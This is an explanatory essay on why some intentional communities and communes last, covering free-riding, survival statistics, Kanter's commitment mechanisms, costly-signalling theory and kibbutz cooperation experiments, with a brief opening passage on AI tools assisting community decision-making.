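# What keeps self-governing communities together, and what it implies for AI-assisted governance

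## What is a self-governing community, and what does it mean for one to last?

An intentional community is a group of people from more than one family who choose to live together for a shared purpose. A commune is an intentional community that shares much of its property, work or income. America has had such groups since at least 1663. Most were short-lived, but a few have lasted for generations, and sociologists, historians and economists have spent decades trying to explain the difference. Communes suit research better than nations or loose social movements because each has one location, a known membership and a stated aim, and a researcher can follow it from founding to end.

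Researchers often call a community a commune even when it doesn't require members to share income. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, call all 454 groups in their American sample communes, but only 83 of the 327 that reported on income required members to share it. A result about "communes" may therefore apply to people who share housing and some meals but not income.

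The Hutterites are a good example of the religious colony. They belong to an Anabaptist movement that began in Europe in the 1500s, and they live in farming colonies that hold property in common. The historian Tim Miller (2019) puts them at some 500 colonies and 50,000 people in North America. A kibbutz is an Israeli settlement, traditionally a farm, that its members own and run together. Smith, in *Intentional Communities*, reports that there were 270 kibbutzim with 125,000 members at the end of the 1990s, and that by then fewer kept a common dining room and children tended to live with their parents. Twin Oaks, in Virginia, is a secular commune founded in 1967, partly on principles from B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*. Its members pool their income and owe the community a quota of labour credits. A. Allen Butcher, writing in the magazine *Communities* for the group's fiftieth anniversary,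 stressed that an hour of any work earns the same credit, whether it is cooking or carpentry. Cohousing involves much less sharing. Households have private homes and separate incomes, and share a common house, some meals and the upkeep of the grounds. EcoVillage at Ithaca, in New York State, is a cohousing community with an environmental purpose.

Whether a community is self-governing depends on where authority lies. Cardiff Met's *10 Criteria for Intentional Community* reproduces Barry Shenker's list of criteria, one of which is that authority comes ultimately from the community, or from people it appoints, and not from the individual. An assembly that seeks everyone's agreement meets this test, and so does a colony under elected elders. According to Smith, Mao Zedong organised 500 million Chinese peasants into 24,000 communes, but these fail the test because the state imposed them.

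In AI-assisted governance, such a group uses software to help run itself, but the members still make the decisions. The software, today usually a language model, may collect members' views, draft a statement that most of them could accept, keep a record of rules, or help two people work through a dispute. In *Lasting Lessons About Intentional Communities*, a study of New Zealand, Sargisson and Sargent (2004) list "Do we allow dogs?" among the questions that most communities face. A model could read a note from each resident, draft a rule about dogs and revise it after objections, and the residents would still adopt or reject it. If the software made that decision, the group would fail Shenker's test.

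### Shared work and free-riding

A community that lives off common work has to get the work done, whatever its creed. Suppose fifty people share their income equally, and one more hour in the fields brings in 20 dollars. The member who works that hour receives 40 cents of it. In general, if the hour is worth *v* dollars to a group of *n* members, and the worker would need *c* dollars to make up for the effort, the group gains whenever *v* is greater than *c*, but the worker gains only when *v*/*n* is greater than *c*. A member who skips the hour loses 40 cents and still gets a full share of what the other forty-nine produce. Taking a share of what the group produces without doing one's share of the work is called free-riding, and if everyone does it, the group soon has very little to share.

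In *The Success of American Communes*, an economic analysis of 281 communes, Thies calls free-riding a severe problem for communes because they divide wealth and income equally. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, go further and treat cooperative labour as a problem that every commune must solve to survive. Bader and colleagues point out that free-riders lower the group's average commitment as well as draining its resources. Members who would happily have done their fair share stop when they see others doing less.

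The arithmetic probably overstates the danger. People join communes for friends and a purpose as well as for income, and in a group of fifty everyone knows who missed their work. Still, the danger helps explain some otherwise odd institutions. Labour credits record each person's contribution. Strict rules about dress, drink or property may put off people who want the benefits without the work. A community can also reduce the problem by sharing less, and Thies found that communes which allowed some private property were more likely to succeed. Cohousing groups, which don't pool incomes, have a milder version of the problem with cleaning, repairs and meetings. Governing is also shared work, and members who don't help prepare a decision still benefit when others prepare it well.

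### How long communities live

The classic figures come from Stephan and Stephan (1973), who studied the 143 American communities founded between 1776 and 1900 for which they could readily find records, in *Religion and the Survival of Utopian Communities*. Bader and colleagues report that 17% of the secular communities in that study survived for ten years, compared with 63% of the religious ones. The study counted a community as religious only if all its members practised a single faith. The secular group therefore included communities with several religions as well as those with none, so the gap may be due as much to agreement among members as to religious belief.

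Later research expresses such differences in two ways. The first is the hazard of dissolution, the chance that a surviving community breaks up in a given year. If the hazard *h* is the same every year, the share of communities alive after ten years is (1 − *h*)^10. On this simple assumption, the secular group's 17% survival implies a hazard of about 16% a year, or roughly one community in six, and the religious group's 63% implies about 4.5%, or one in twenty-two.

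In practice, a community's risk of ending changes with age. James Kitts, in *Paradise Lost?* (2009), analysed the deaths of American communes from 1609 to 1965 and found strong support for both maturation, which makes an organisation safer as it settles down, and senescence, which makes it more fragile as it grows old. Bader and colleagues, who followed communities from 1995 to 2000, found that each additional year of age raised the odds of survival by about 8%. Some of that increase can arise without any single community becoming safer, because the weakest fold first, which raises the average odds among those that remain.

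The other measure is the odds ratio. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 63% survival rate means odds of 63 to 37, or 1.70, and a 17% rate means odds of 17 to 83, or 0.20. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, about 8.3. The ratio of the two percentages is only 3.7, so readers who mistake the odds ratio for it will overestimate the effect.

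Researchers use odds ratios, despite their awkwardness, because they come from logistic regression, a common statistical method that can hold other factors fixed. The Stephans' percentages don't adjust for other factors, and religious communities might also have been larger or richer. Bader and colleagues report an odds ratio of 2.54 for communities that own their land, after allowing for size, age, religion, leadership and several other factors. They describe these communities as two and a half times more likely to survive, which confuses odds with probability. In their raw data, 90.1% of the landowning communities survived the five years, compared with 81.8% of the others, a real but modest difference. Owning land may not have caused this difference, since, as they acknowledge, ownership could simply be a sign of sound finances.

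In their model, doubling a community's membership raises its odds of survival by about 39%. They write that every 1% of extra membership made a community 60% more likely to survive, but they entered size as a natural logarithm, so the 60% is the rise in the odds for a community about 2.7 times as large.

### Why famous survivors mislead

Drawing lessons only from communities that lasted is survivorship bias. Hutterite colonies, for example, have a common faith, plain dress and strict rules, and these may be what holds the colonies together. But we can't conclude that without also counting the communities with the same faith, dress and rules that fell apart within a few years. This bias is a particular danger in this field because members of long-lived communities write memoirs, keep archives and receive visitors.

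Large samples reduce the bias but don't remove it. A group that quarrelled and scattered within months leaves few records, so a study that relies on readily available ones, as the Stephans' did, probably makes communities look more durable than they were. Bader and colleagues began with 550 communities from a 1995 directory. They searched newsletters, telephone listings and the internet and wrote to the last known addresses, but could not trace 96 communities, which they excluded. Of the remaining 454, 85 (19%) had disbanded by 2000. They think many of the missing 96 had disbanded too. If all of them had, the figure would be 33%, and the yearly rate of disbanding would be nearly 8% instead of about 4%. The sample also misses many of the earliest failures, because a community had to last long enough to enter the directory.

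Miller had the same problem with a database of 3,000 American communes. Founding dates are often available, but dissolution dates are much harder to find because many communities fade away without anyone recording when. As a rough test of endurance, he counted the communities that had been active in three or more different decades and found just over 800. He calls the measure flawed, and it is generous, since a commune that ran from 1969 to 1980 would count after eleven years. The 800 also include many student housing co-operatives and Buddhist monasteries, where the institution continues while residents come and go. Miller concludes that most communities end with their founders' generation or soon after.

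### Is a long life a success?

The best-known threshold comes from the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter. In *Commitment and Community* (1972), her book on the sacrifices and ties that bind members to a commune, she counted a nineteenth-century community as successful if it lasted 25 years, roughly a generation. In a passage Sargisson and Sargent quote at length, she argued that longevity is easy to measure and that the overriding goal of many of those communities was "simply to exist", as a permanent order that embodied their ideals. Her standard seems fair to groups like the Shakers, who meant to build something permanent.

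Kanter's line is much less fair to a group that never intended to be permanent. Deborah Altus makes this objection in the Foundation for Intentional Community's *The Value of Community* (2017), citing three women in Pittsburgh who set up house together and agreed to stay for five to ten years. They stayed for eleven, closed the household on good terms and regarded it as a success, but by Kanter's line it failed. New Harmony, which the reformer Robert Owen ran in Indiana from 1825 to 1827, also failed by that line, although historians credit it with an influence on public education, libraries and women's rights that few long-lived communes can match.

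It is sometimes unclear whether a community has ended. Metcalf, who has studied intentional communities for 45 years, observes that most grow more individualistic until nothing communal remains, rather than collapsing. The Amana Colonies in Iowa gave up communal living in 1932, but the Amana Church continues and the Amana Society still owns land collectively. The historian Donald Pitzer argues from such cases that communal living is often one phase of a longer movement, which should be judged as a whole. Religion Watch's *Findings & Footnotes* (2024) summarises Dan McKanan's proposal to set aside success and failure and study how communities change between generations. Some remain closed societies, some evolve beyond communal life, and some, like the kibbutzim, keep communal features while making it easier to belong.

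Scholars have proposed several alternatives to the 25-year threshold. Wagner (1985), in *Success in Intentional Communities*, set out seven possible measures, including longevity, and concluded that scholars would do better to drop the word "success" entirely. Most later scholars have instead chosen a different measure. In *Measuring Success in Intentional Communities*, Rubin, Willis and Ludwig (2019) propose members' satisfaction with how their community pursues its purpose. They surveyed this in existing communities, many of them too young for a 25-year test. Others would judge a community by whether it met its own stated goals or influenced the society around it.

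Each of these measures has a weakness that longevity lacks. Unhappy members leave, so a survey of those who remain is likely to overstate satisfaction, which is survivorship bias among members rather than communities. A group can set itself easy goals or revise them. Influence is hard to trace, and New Harmony's did little for members who had hoped to grow old there. But longevity has the most serious weakness, because it doesn't measure how a community treats its members. Sargisson and Sargent ask whether a long-lived community that mistreats its members is a success.

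Most of the statistical work measures survival because archives hold dates but seldom record whether people were content. Bader and colleagues sensibly study survival without calling it success. A long life is decent evidence that a group kept enough members, and got enough work out of them, to carry on. Kanter looked for how nineteenth-century communes did this.

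## Do costly commitments keep a community together?

In *Commitment and Social Organization*, Kanter (1968) argued that lasting communities asked more of their members. She compared 30 American communities founded before the Civil War, nine of which met her threshold of lasting 25 years, and looked for practices that set those nine apart from the other 21. She sorted the practices into six processes, two for each of three kinds of commitment.

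Continuance commitment is a member's judgement that staying is worth more than leaving. Sacrifice supports it, because people tend to value what they have given something up for. Investment also supports it, because members who leave can't take back the money, property or years of work they put in. Cohesion commitment is attachment to the other members. It grows through renunciation, giving up relationships that compete with the group, and through communion, sharing meals, labour and ceremonies. Control commitment is acceptance of the group's norms as right. Kanter traced it to mortification, in which members open their private selves to the group through confession or public criticism, and to surrender, in which they accept the authority of something greater than themselves. Her 1972 book renames surrender as transcendence. *Commitment and Community*, a Talking About Organizations podcast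 episode about the book, calls the three kinds of commitment instrumental, affective and moral.

The Shakers were celibate, while the Oneida community in New York treated all its adult members as married to one another. Both rules kept couples from forming private alliances that competed with the group. Sacrifice could extend to many parts of daily life. At Ephrata, a German religious commune founded in Pennsylvania in 1732, the brothers and sisters wore rough wool, went barefoot when they could and pulled their own carts. Thies reports that their hallways were only 20 inches wide, to remind them constantly that the way to life is narrow.

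Kanter found that such practices generally separated the lasting communities from the short-lived ones, but her sample was small for the number of practices she examined. Suppose seven of the nine lasting communities (78%) used a particular practice, and nine of the other 21 (43%) did. A gap at least that wide in that direction would turn up by chance about one time in twelve, so anyone who checks a long list of practices will find a few like it even if none of the practices matters. Chance is a poorer explanation of the overall pattern, in which the lasting groups tended to use more of the practices. But those groups were also overwhelmingly religious, and with nine of them Kanter could not separate the effect of strict rules from the effect of a shared faith.

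Many of the practices on her list are costly requirements, rules that make members give something up, such as alcohol, private property or outside contacts. It isn't obvious why these rules would help keep a community together. A ban on coffee, for example, doesn't help the community grow food, and it gives members a reason to leave.

### Screening out free-riders

Kanter's processes work mostly on people who have already joined, whereas signalling theory is about who joins. Every community wants members who will do their share of the work, but a free-rider will promise this as readily as anyone, so the promise is weak evidence of commitment. A costly signal is an act that shows commitment because an uncommitted person would find it too burdensome to imitate. The anthropologist William Irons proposed that religious practice is such a signal of commitment to a group. Members who trust the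 signal can cooperate without constantly watching one another.

*Why Aren't We All Hutterites?* (Sosis 2003) illustrates the idea with Jean Ensminger's account of how Islam spread through Africa. Long-distance trade depended on credit, which required trust. Converts had to pray daily, give up alcohol, fast during Ramadan and make the pilgrimage to Mecca. A trader who did all this acquired a reputation for honesty, and other Muslims would lend to him.

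The economist Laurence Iannaccone's *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming any special religious motive. It models a religion as a club in which each member benefits when the others take part wholeheartedly. Odd prohibitions can benefit rational members of such a club in two ways. They put off people who meant to rely on the efforts of others without contributing much, and they make life outside the group less rewarding, so that those who join put more into life inside it. If a commune bans alcohol, for example, a member who used to spend Saturday night at the tavern in town will enjoy the trip less if he has to drink water, and the commune's own supper becomes the better option. Economists would call this second effect a price effect, and it doesn't depend on keeping anyone out.

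In 1994 Iannaccone used the same argument to explain why strict American churches were thriving while lenient ones declined. The basic model doesn't easily explain why churches that have grown old and large often relax their rules and survive. One plausible reason is that such churches recruit mainly among their members' children, who grew up in the congregation and so don't need to prove their sincerity to it.

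### When does a signal work?

A requirement can screen out uncommitted people only if it burdens them more than it burdens committed people. If the burden were the same for everyone, joining would be worthwhile either for everyone or for no one.

Let *B* be the value of membership to a person, over and above the best life available outside. The community imposes *n* requirements. Each costs a committed member *c* and a free-rider *f*, in the same units as *B*. A committed person joins when the total cost is no more than the benefit, which means *n* × *c* ≤ *B*. A free-rider stays away when *n* × *f* > *B*. Dividing the first condition by *c* and the second by *f* gives the range in which only the committed join:

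*B*/*f* < *n* ≤ *B*/*c*

Suppose membership is worth 100, and each requirement reduces that value by 8 for a committed member and by 20 for a free-rider. Then the number of requirements, *n*, must be more than 5 and no more than 12.5, so the community needs between 6 and 12. With five, a free-rider breaks even and may as well join. With six, he would lose 20, while a committed member would still gain 52. With twelve, the committed member would gain only 4, and with thirteen he would lose 4, so the community would drive away the people it wants to attract.

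In this example, six requirements are also best for the members, because each additional one costs them 8 and keeps nobody else out. Sosis reaches the same conclusion with his own model. How strict a group has to be depends on the cost of its rules to potential free-riders, not to believers.

The workable range also depends on conditions outside the community. If life elsewhere improves and *B* falls to 60, the range becomes 4 to 7, and a community that keeps ten requirements will lose members who are as devoted as before. If *c* is close to *f*, there may be no workable number. With *B* at 100, *f* at 20 and *c* at 18, *n* would have to be more than 5 and less than 5.6, and there is no whole number in that range.

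The formula assumes the benefit is the same for everyone, which slightly favors the theory, because a free-rider also saves himself the work. If skipping the work is worth another 25 to him, he stays away only when 20*n* exceeds 125, so the community needs at least seven requirements to keep him out.

### Why would the same rule cost two people different amounts?

An hour of prayer takes an hour from a sceptic and an hour from a believer. Sosis argues that the difference lies in what each thinks he is missing. A person who believes that breaking a fast leads to eternal damnation gives up very little by not eating. The sceptic is just hungry, and hungrier each hour. If *B*r is the benefit of living among believers and *B*s the benefit of living among sceptics, a ritual keeps out free-riders without putting off believers when

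perceived cost to a believer < *B*r − *B*s < perceived cost to a sceptic

This is the same condition as before, where *B* is the difference between the two benefits, and *n* × *c* and *n* × *f* are the two costs.

It is also his answer to the question in his title. Hutterites have had very large families, so an evolutionary biologist might wonder why everyone else isn't trying to join. Nothing physically prevents an outsider from following the rules, but he would have to give up musical instruments, radios, jewellery, tobacco, dancing and gambling, limit his contact with outsiders, worship every day and eat three communal meals a day with prayers before and after. A believer may be glad to do these things, but most other people find these demands absurd, whatever the colony offers in return.

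On this account, belief comes partly from practice. Someone who repeats a ritual in public every week while doubting what it stands for will feel the contradiction and tend either to start believing or to stop attending. This widens the gap between *c* and *f* over time, since the people who stay are increasingly those for whom the ritual is no burden. The effect of practice on belief may also explain private prayer, which can't signal anything because nobody sees it. If praying alone keeps belief strong, it makes the public duties feel lighter. But practice doesn't always produce belief. Jews in Spain whom the authorities forced to live as Christians often kept their own faith in secret, and Sosis takes such cases to show that rituals must still be costly enough to deter a determined sceptic.

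The theory's weak point is that *c* and *f* are perceptions, which no archive records. One can always say that members who stayed in a strict commune found its rules a small burden, and that those who left had come to find them too great a burden. To test the theory, a researcher has to identify the free-riders by some means other than watching who stays.

### An experiment without a creed

Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues (2013), in *Endogenous Group Formation Via Unproductive Costs*, did this in a laboratory with 120 students at George Mason University. In the basic game, each player in a group of four received ten tokens and divided them between a private account and a group account. A token in the private account paid its owner one experimental dollar. A token in the group account paid 0.40 to each player, or 1.60 altogether. Each player therefore earned most by giving nothing to the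 group account, even though the group as a whole earned most if everyone gave everything.

In the sacrifice version, players first chose how much of their private return to give up, from 5% to 45%, and nobody received the sacrificed money. The experimenters grouped people who made similar choices and applied each group's average sacrifice to all its members. To identify free-riders, they asked every player how much he or she would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. About a quarter would contribute nothing, however much the others contributed.

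Those free-riders chose to sacrifice more than the minimum only about 16% of the time, compared with between 42% and 59% for the other types of player. Among students who had already played the basic game, members of the sacrificing groups gave an average of 3.75 tokens, while members of the groups that sacrificed the minimum gave 1.34. Among students new to the game, the averages were 4.89 and 2.50.

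Some of that extra giving came from the price effect rather than screening. In a group that sacrificed the minimum, a token was worth 0.95 to a player who kept it and 0.40 to one who gave it away, so giving cost 0.55. At the maximum sacrifice, it cost only 0.15. Players in the stricter groups earned slightly more on average, but they were also more likely to end up worse off, because some free-riders still got in. More than half the students preferred to sacrifice as little as the rules allowed.

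Still, the free-riders mostly stayed away, even though the players shared no doctrine and didn't know who the others were. Aimone and colleagues point out that this counts against the idea that people join strict groups simply because they like strictness. But the sessions lasted about two and a half hours, and a commune needs members who will keep making sacrifices for decades.

### Eighty-three communes

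Evidence over decades has to come from history. Sosis (2000) compared 200 American communes, mostly from the nineteenth century, and found that 39% of the religious ones still existed twenty years after their founding, against 6% of the secular ones. This fits the Stephans' earlier figures. We can't tell from these figures whether the religious communes lasted because of their beliefs or because of what they demanded of members.

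To separate the two, Sosis and Bressler collected histories of 83 nineteenth-century American communes, 30 religious and 53 secular, and checked each for 22 kinds of costly requirement. These included food taboos, fasts, and limits on possessions, marriage, sex and contact with the outside world. A commune's score was the number of requirements that the sources attributed to it. If the sources did not mention a requirement, the coders recorded it as absent.

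The median religious commune lasted 25 years, and the median secular one lasted 5. Religious communes imposed an average of 7.0 requirements, compared with 3.0 for secular ones. If requirements keep communes together, the difference in their number might account for the whole difference in lifespan.

To find out, Sosis and Bressler estimated the yearly hazard of dissolution. Their second model gives the number of requirements a separate effect in religious and in secular communes. For a religious commune with *n* requirements, it works like this:

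*z* = −2.438 − 0.005 − 0.146*n*

yearly hazard = e^*z* / (1 + e^*z*)

The first number is the starting point for every commune, the second is the effect of being religious, and the third is the effect of each requirement in a religious commune. For a religious commune with two requirements, *z* is −2.735, which gives a hazard of 6.1%, while for one with ten, *z* is −3.903 and the hazard is 2.0%. If the hazard stayed the same each year, the difference would add up as follows.

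| Requirements in a religious commune | Chance of breaking up in a given year | Share still alive after 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 12% |
| 2 | 6.1% | 21% |
| 7 | 3.0% | 46% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 61% |

These figures agree fairly well with the raw data. The model gives a hazard of 3.0% for a religious commune of average strictness. At that rate, half of such communes would be gone after 22 or 23 years, close to the actual median of 25.

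The model's coefficient for religion is only −0.005, which implies that a religious commune with no costly requirements would have the same 8.0% hazard as a secular commune with none. On these estimates, shared faith without demanding rules does not help a commune survive. Bader and colleagues also found no significant direct effect of religion in their modern sample after allowing for other factors.

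Requirements also had no detectable effect in secular communes. The coefficient for each requirement is +0.077, which would mean that each extra one raises the odds of breaking up by 8%, but the estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Requirements could still make a difference to secular groups. The average secular commune had only three, so the data contain little evidence about how one with ten would fare.

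The model can't show where strictness becomes too much, because it assumes that every additional requirement in a religious commune cuts the odds of breaking up by the same 14%. Signalling theory, however, predicts that at some point committed members start to leave. The count also gives a ban on alcohol the same weight as celibacy. Few requirements could be harder to fake than celibacy, but a group that adopts it has to find all its new members outside. The Harmony Society, a German religious commune whose leader George Rapp taught that sex was wrong even within marriage, had 1,000 members in 1817. Thies describes how it then slowly shrank as those members grew old and died.

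### Missing rules in the records

Counting unmentioned rules as absent is a more serious problem, because it could produce the main result by itself. Suppose two religious communes each impose eight requirements. One lasts forty years, and its members leave diaries, rulebooks and memoirs that mention all eight. The other falls apart in two years, and all that survives is a newspaper article that mentions three. In the data, the first has eight requirements and the second has three. It looks as if strictness kept the first one going, though the two were equally strict.

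A commune that survives for fifty years has more time to adopt rules, such as a dress code, and to leave records of them than one that closes in its second year. With a single score for each commune, it is hard to tell whether the rules came early or accumulated as the commune aged.

The secular communes provide a partial check. If better records alone explained the result, long-lived secular communes should also appear stricter than short-lived ones, and they don't. But half the secular communes were gone within five years, so fewer lasted long enough to leave extensive records, and the same bias would be harder to detect among them. The bias may also have widened the gap between the two averages of 7.0 and 3.0, since the religious communes lasted longer and probably left more records.

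So the finding is suggestive, and the 14% per requirement is best read as an upper estimate. It would have been better to code each requirement as present, absent or unknown, and to compare only communes with similarly full records.

### Why only the religious ones?

If the result is real, signalling theory has trouble explaining it, because the theory's condition for a working signal does not involve belief in God. A socialist colony can forbid alcohol and demand its members' savings, and these rules ought to deter free-riders there too. Iannaccone explicitly extended his model to nonreligious groups, and the students in the laboratory screened one another without any creed.

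Sunk investment, the idea behind Kanter's process of sacrifice, has the same difficulty. Psychologists have good evidence that people who suffer to get into a group value it more. In a 1959 experiment, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills had some college women read obscene words aloud before they could join a discussion group about sex. All the women then heard a recording of a deliberately dull discussion, and those who had gone through the embarrassment rated it more highly. Sosis cites this work to help explain why costly rituals strengthen attachment. But giving up meat and savings should attach people to a secular utopia as strongly as to a religious one.

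Signalling theory could still be right if *c* and *f* are too close together in secular communes. A keen socialist and an idle one may miss coffee about equally, and if nothing makes the rule feel lighter to the keen one, adding more such rules won't separate them. But this doesn't explain why religious rules would come to feel light when secular ones don't.

Sosis and Bressler looked for an answer in the work of Roy Rappaport, an anthropologist who studied ritual in New Guinea. Rappaport argued that religious rituals rest on statements that no experience can refute, such as that God is one, and that a community's rules become sacred through their connection to these statements. Members then regard the rules as simply right. A secular commune usually has to give practical reasons. If it bans alcohol because drinking hurts the harvest, a member can point out that the harvest was fine in the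 year when everyone drank, and question the ban. Members then begin to resent the rule as a sacrifice with a doubtful benefit. A good harvest would not give members who believe that God forbids alcohol the same reason to doubt the ban.

This explanation fits the pattern better than the others do, but Sosis and Bressler used it to explain a result they already had, and their data contain no measure of sanctity. It also separates the religious from the secular too sharply. Many socialists have held doctrines that practical failure could not shake, and religious communities do revise their rules for practical reasons. The natural test would compare secular communes that treat their rules as matters of principle with secular communes that defend them as useful. If Rappaport was right, rules should help the first group stay together but not the second.

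In 2009 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich offered a different account, based on how people acquire beliefs. Anyone can profess a belief to manipulate others, so a sensible learner pays attention to whether the speaker acts on it. A man who tells you a mushroom is safe is much more convincing if he eats one. Henrich called such acts credibility-enhancing displays. He showed in a mathematical model that a population can settle into either of two stable states. In one, nobody holds the costly belief or follows the practice that goes with it. In the other, everybody does, and the belief persists because each new learner sees others living by it.

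A costly signal helps the other members decide whom to trust, whereas the displays Henrich describes persuade them, or their children, that the belief is true. A girl who grows up in a colony where adults fast, dress plainly and own nothing has strong evidence that they mean what they say about God. If Henrich is right, strict rules matter most for communities that hope to outlive their founders.

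Henrich's account can explain some secular failures. A child who watches adults give up coffee will learn little about whether they believe in a theory of cooperative production. But a man who signs his farm over to a socialist colony shows his commitment about as convincingly as anyone could, and Henrich's account gives no obvious reason why that should work less well than a religious sacrifice. Sosis and Bressler's score adds together requirements about property, diet and sex, so we can't tell from it whether some secular requirements helped while others did harm.

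All these explanations predict that stricter communes will tend to last longer, so comparing communes' rules and lifespans can't distinguish between them. They differ in what they predict about individual people. If signalling is the main mechanism, strict rules should mostly change who applies. If sunk investment is, the members who gave up most should be the least likely to leave, even among people who were equally keen when they arrived. If Henrich is right, the difference should show up a generation later, in how many of the children stay.

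## Does the commitment finding hold for other data and living communities?

Other data on past communes partly support Kanter. Thies scored 281 communes founded between 1683 and 1937 on an index of commitment and found that those with higher scores were more likely to succeed. Hugh Gardner found the same among hippie-era communes, although Bader and colleagues note that in his data the communes that shared more had shorter lives. Thies's result on private property is consistent with this. Giving things up may therefore help a commune even where pooling everything doesn't. Free-riding would help explain the difference, because pooling income rewards people who don't work and banning alcohol doesn't.

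### Communities that were alive in 1995

Bader and colleagues ran a larger test, a five-year study of communities that still existed at its start. Of the religious communities, 86% survived until 2000, compared with 78% of the others. That gap was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for eight other factors in a regression. They concluded that earlier studies had almost invariably been wrong to credit religion with a direct effect.

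That conclusion is too strong. The odds ratio for religion fell from 1.77 in the raw figures to 1.48 in the regression, so some association remained. The sample also fell from 453 communities to 233, because many had left at least one question blank. By a rough calculation, even the raw odds ratio would not have been statistically significant in a sample that small.

| Factor in the regression by Bader and colleagues | Odds ratio for survival | Statistically significant? |
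|---|---|---|
| Community owns its land | 2.54 | Yes |
| Twice as many members | 1.39 | Yes |
| One more year of age | 1.08 | Yes |
| Rural location | 2.05 | No |
| Fee for joining | 2.02 | No |
| Religious path | 1.48 | No |
| Shared meals, per step up in frequency | 1.19 | No |
| Recognised leader | 0.81 | No |
| Income sharing | 0.45 | No |

The estimated effect of joining fees is almost as large as that of land ownership and in the direction signalling theory predicts, but it is much less certain. The usual 95% range for a result like this runs from no benefit, or even some harm, to at least a fourfold rise in the odds, so the study doesn't show that fees are useless. Income sharing may well have shortened communities' lives, but that estimate is just as uncertain.

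Missing answers cause another problem. Bader and colleagues judged them to be essentially random, but their survival figures suggest otherwise. About 14% of the communities that answered the question on land ownership disbanded, while the figure works out at about 43% for the 72 that didn't. Struggling groups may have been less likely to answer every question. Dropping communities with missing answers needn't bias the odds ratios, but it probably left fewer than 40 disbanded communities from which to estimate the effects of nine factors.

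The study is also a weak test of strictness. It had no data on celibacy, dress or food rules. It also missed many of the strictest communities in America, because the directory left out monasteries and Hutterite colonies and, by one estimate, another 700 communes refused to be listed.

### Land, size and age

Land ownership has the clearest practical explanation. A landlord can raise the rent or sell, and if one member owns the land, everyone else depends on that member's goodwill. Red Mountain, a Californian community formed in 1994, disbanded four years later after the sale of its land. Only 37% of the religious communities owned all their land, compared with nearly 58% of the others, which should have made the religious communities less likely to last.

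But the religious communities were about three and a half years older on average. At 8% a year, that age difference corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.3, so it explains part of their raw advantage. Adjusting for age may also hide some of the benefit of religion. If secular communities tend to fail young, those that reach twenty years are unusually sturdy, and the adjustment compares religious communities of the same age with these survivors.

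The odds ratio of 1.39 for size comes from a sample in which the median community had 15 members, so it mostly describes the difference between a community of ten and one of twenty or thirty. It doesn't show that a community of 400 is more likely to last than one of 200. The anthropologist Christoph Brumann put the favourable range at 75 to 500 members, and Hanna Kienzler found that Hutterite colonies fit it well, according to Peaceful Societies (2005).

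### What else did the lasting communities share?

In 1988 the sociologist John Hall reanalysed Kanter's data and found what he called two pathways to commitment. As Rubin and colleagues summarise it, these were a common ethnic background and a shared belief in otherworldly powers, to which members directed their rituals. Hall also sorted the communities into five types. The two types built on secular reasoning were short-lived on average, and he thought this was because they had not solved the problem of commitment.

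The ethnic pathway matters because a shared background could explain both why some communities had strict rules and why they lasted. The Harmony Society, the Amana Colonies and Ephrata all began with German-speaking religious migrants, and the Harmonists had left Europe to escape persecution. Members who had crossed the Atlantic together knew each other well, might speak little English and had few relatives nearby to move in with, so they might have stayed even under much looser rules. People willing to emigrate for their faith were also likely to be strict about it.

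Suppose three-quarters of 20 immigrant communes last 25 years, but only a quarter of 20 native-born communes do. Strictness makes no difference in either group, but 16 of the immigrant communes are strict, compared with 4 of the native-born ones. Of the 20 strict communes, 13 will last (12 immigrant and 1 native-born), or 65%. Of the 20 lenient ones, 7 will last (3 immigrant and 4 native-born), or 35%. Strictness appears to nearly double a commune's chances of lasting, but only because most of the strict communes are immigrant ones.

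This kind of confounding could explain why Sosis and Bressler found that requirements predicted survival only in religious communes, if the strictest of those were mostly immigrant sects. Comparing strict and lenient communes separately among immigrants and non-immigrants would remove the problem, but there are few lenient immigrant communes.

Cause and effect can also run the other way, because a community in trouble may drop its rules. This happened on many kibbutzim. *Does It Pay To Pray?* (Ruffle and Sosis, 2003) recounts how soaring interest rates in the mid-1980s hit those that had borrowed heavily. Some then began charging members for electricity and travel, or stopped serving dinner in the communal dining hall, and a few even paid unequal salaries. Someone comparing kibbutzim twenty years later might find that the less communal ones were poorer and blame the loss of communal practices,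 although the debt came first.

In 2002, the anthropologist Jonathan Andelson raised four further objections to Kanter's study. Kanter didn't ask whether communities meant their practices to build commitment. If members are celibate because they believe God requires it, their celibacy may be as much a result of commitment as a cause. She counted practices without measuring how strong each one was, so several mild rules could outweigh one that governed a member's whole life. She recorded a commune as celibate if it had been celibate at any time. And she compared communities on either side of the 25-year line instead of relating the number of practices to how long each community lasted, so a commune that lasted 24 years counted the same as one that lasted two.

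Sosis and Bressler avoid the problem of the 25-year cutoff by estimating the yearly risk that a community dissolves, but their count of requirements is still open to the objections about strength and timing.

### An envelope with a hundred shekels

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by observing how living people cooperate. Ruffle and Sosis did this in 2000 with 558 members of 18 kibbutzim. Seven were religious, and the researchers matched them with 11 secular ones of similar size, age, wealth and degree of privatisation. Orthodox Jewish men are supposed to pray three times a day in a group of at least ten men. Women have no such duty, and most of their rituals take place at home. So men and women in the same religious kibbutz share largely the same beliefs but differ greatly in how much public ritual they perform.

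Each participant played once, at home, with an anonymous member of the same kibbutz. The two had access to an envelope containing 100 shekels, then about $25, and each decided privately how much to take. If their claims came to more than 100, both got nothing. Otherwise each kept what he or she had taken, and the researchers increased the remainder by half and split it equally. If you take *x* and your partner takes *y*, you receive

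*x* + 0.75(100 − *x* − *y*) = 75 + 0.25*x* − 0.75*y*

Each shekel you take therefore gains you a quarter of a shekel and costs your partner three-quarters. You each receive 75 shekels if neither of you takes anything, and 50 if you both take 50. The game resembles life on a kibbutz, where a member who leaves the heating on gets the benefit and everyone shares the bill.

| Group in Ruffle and Sosis's data | Number of people | Average taken (shekels) |
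|---|---|---|
| Religious men who attend synagogue daily | 68 | 27.2 |
| Religious men who attend less often | 34 | 33.1 |
| Religious women | 108 | 33.7 |
| Secular men | 170 | 30.1 |
| Secular women | 172 | 30.5 |
| City residents, in separate games | 61 | 35.6 |

The men who prayed together every day took the least. Religious men who attended less often took about as much as religious women. Secular men and women took nearly the same amount, so men are not simply more generous in this game. Religious women who frequently went to synagogue took no less than other religious women. This makes sense if attendance is a signal only where the community expects it.

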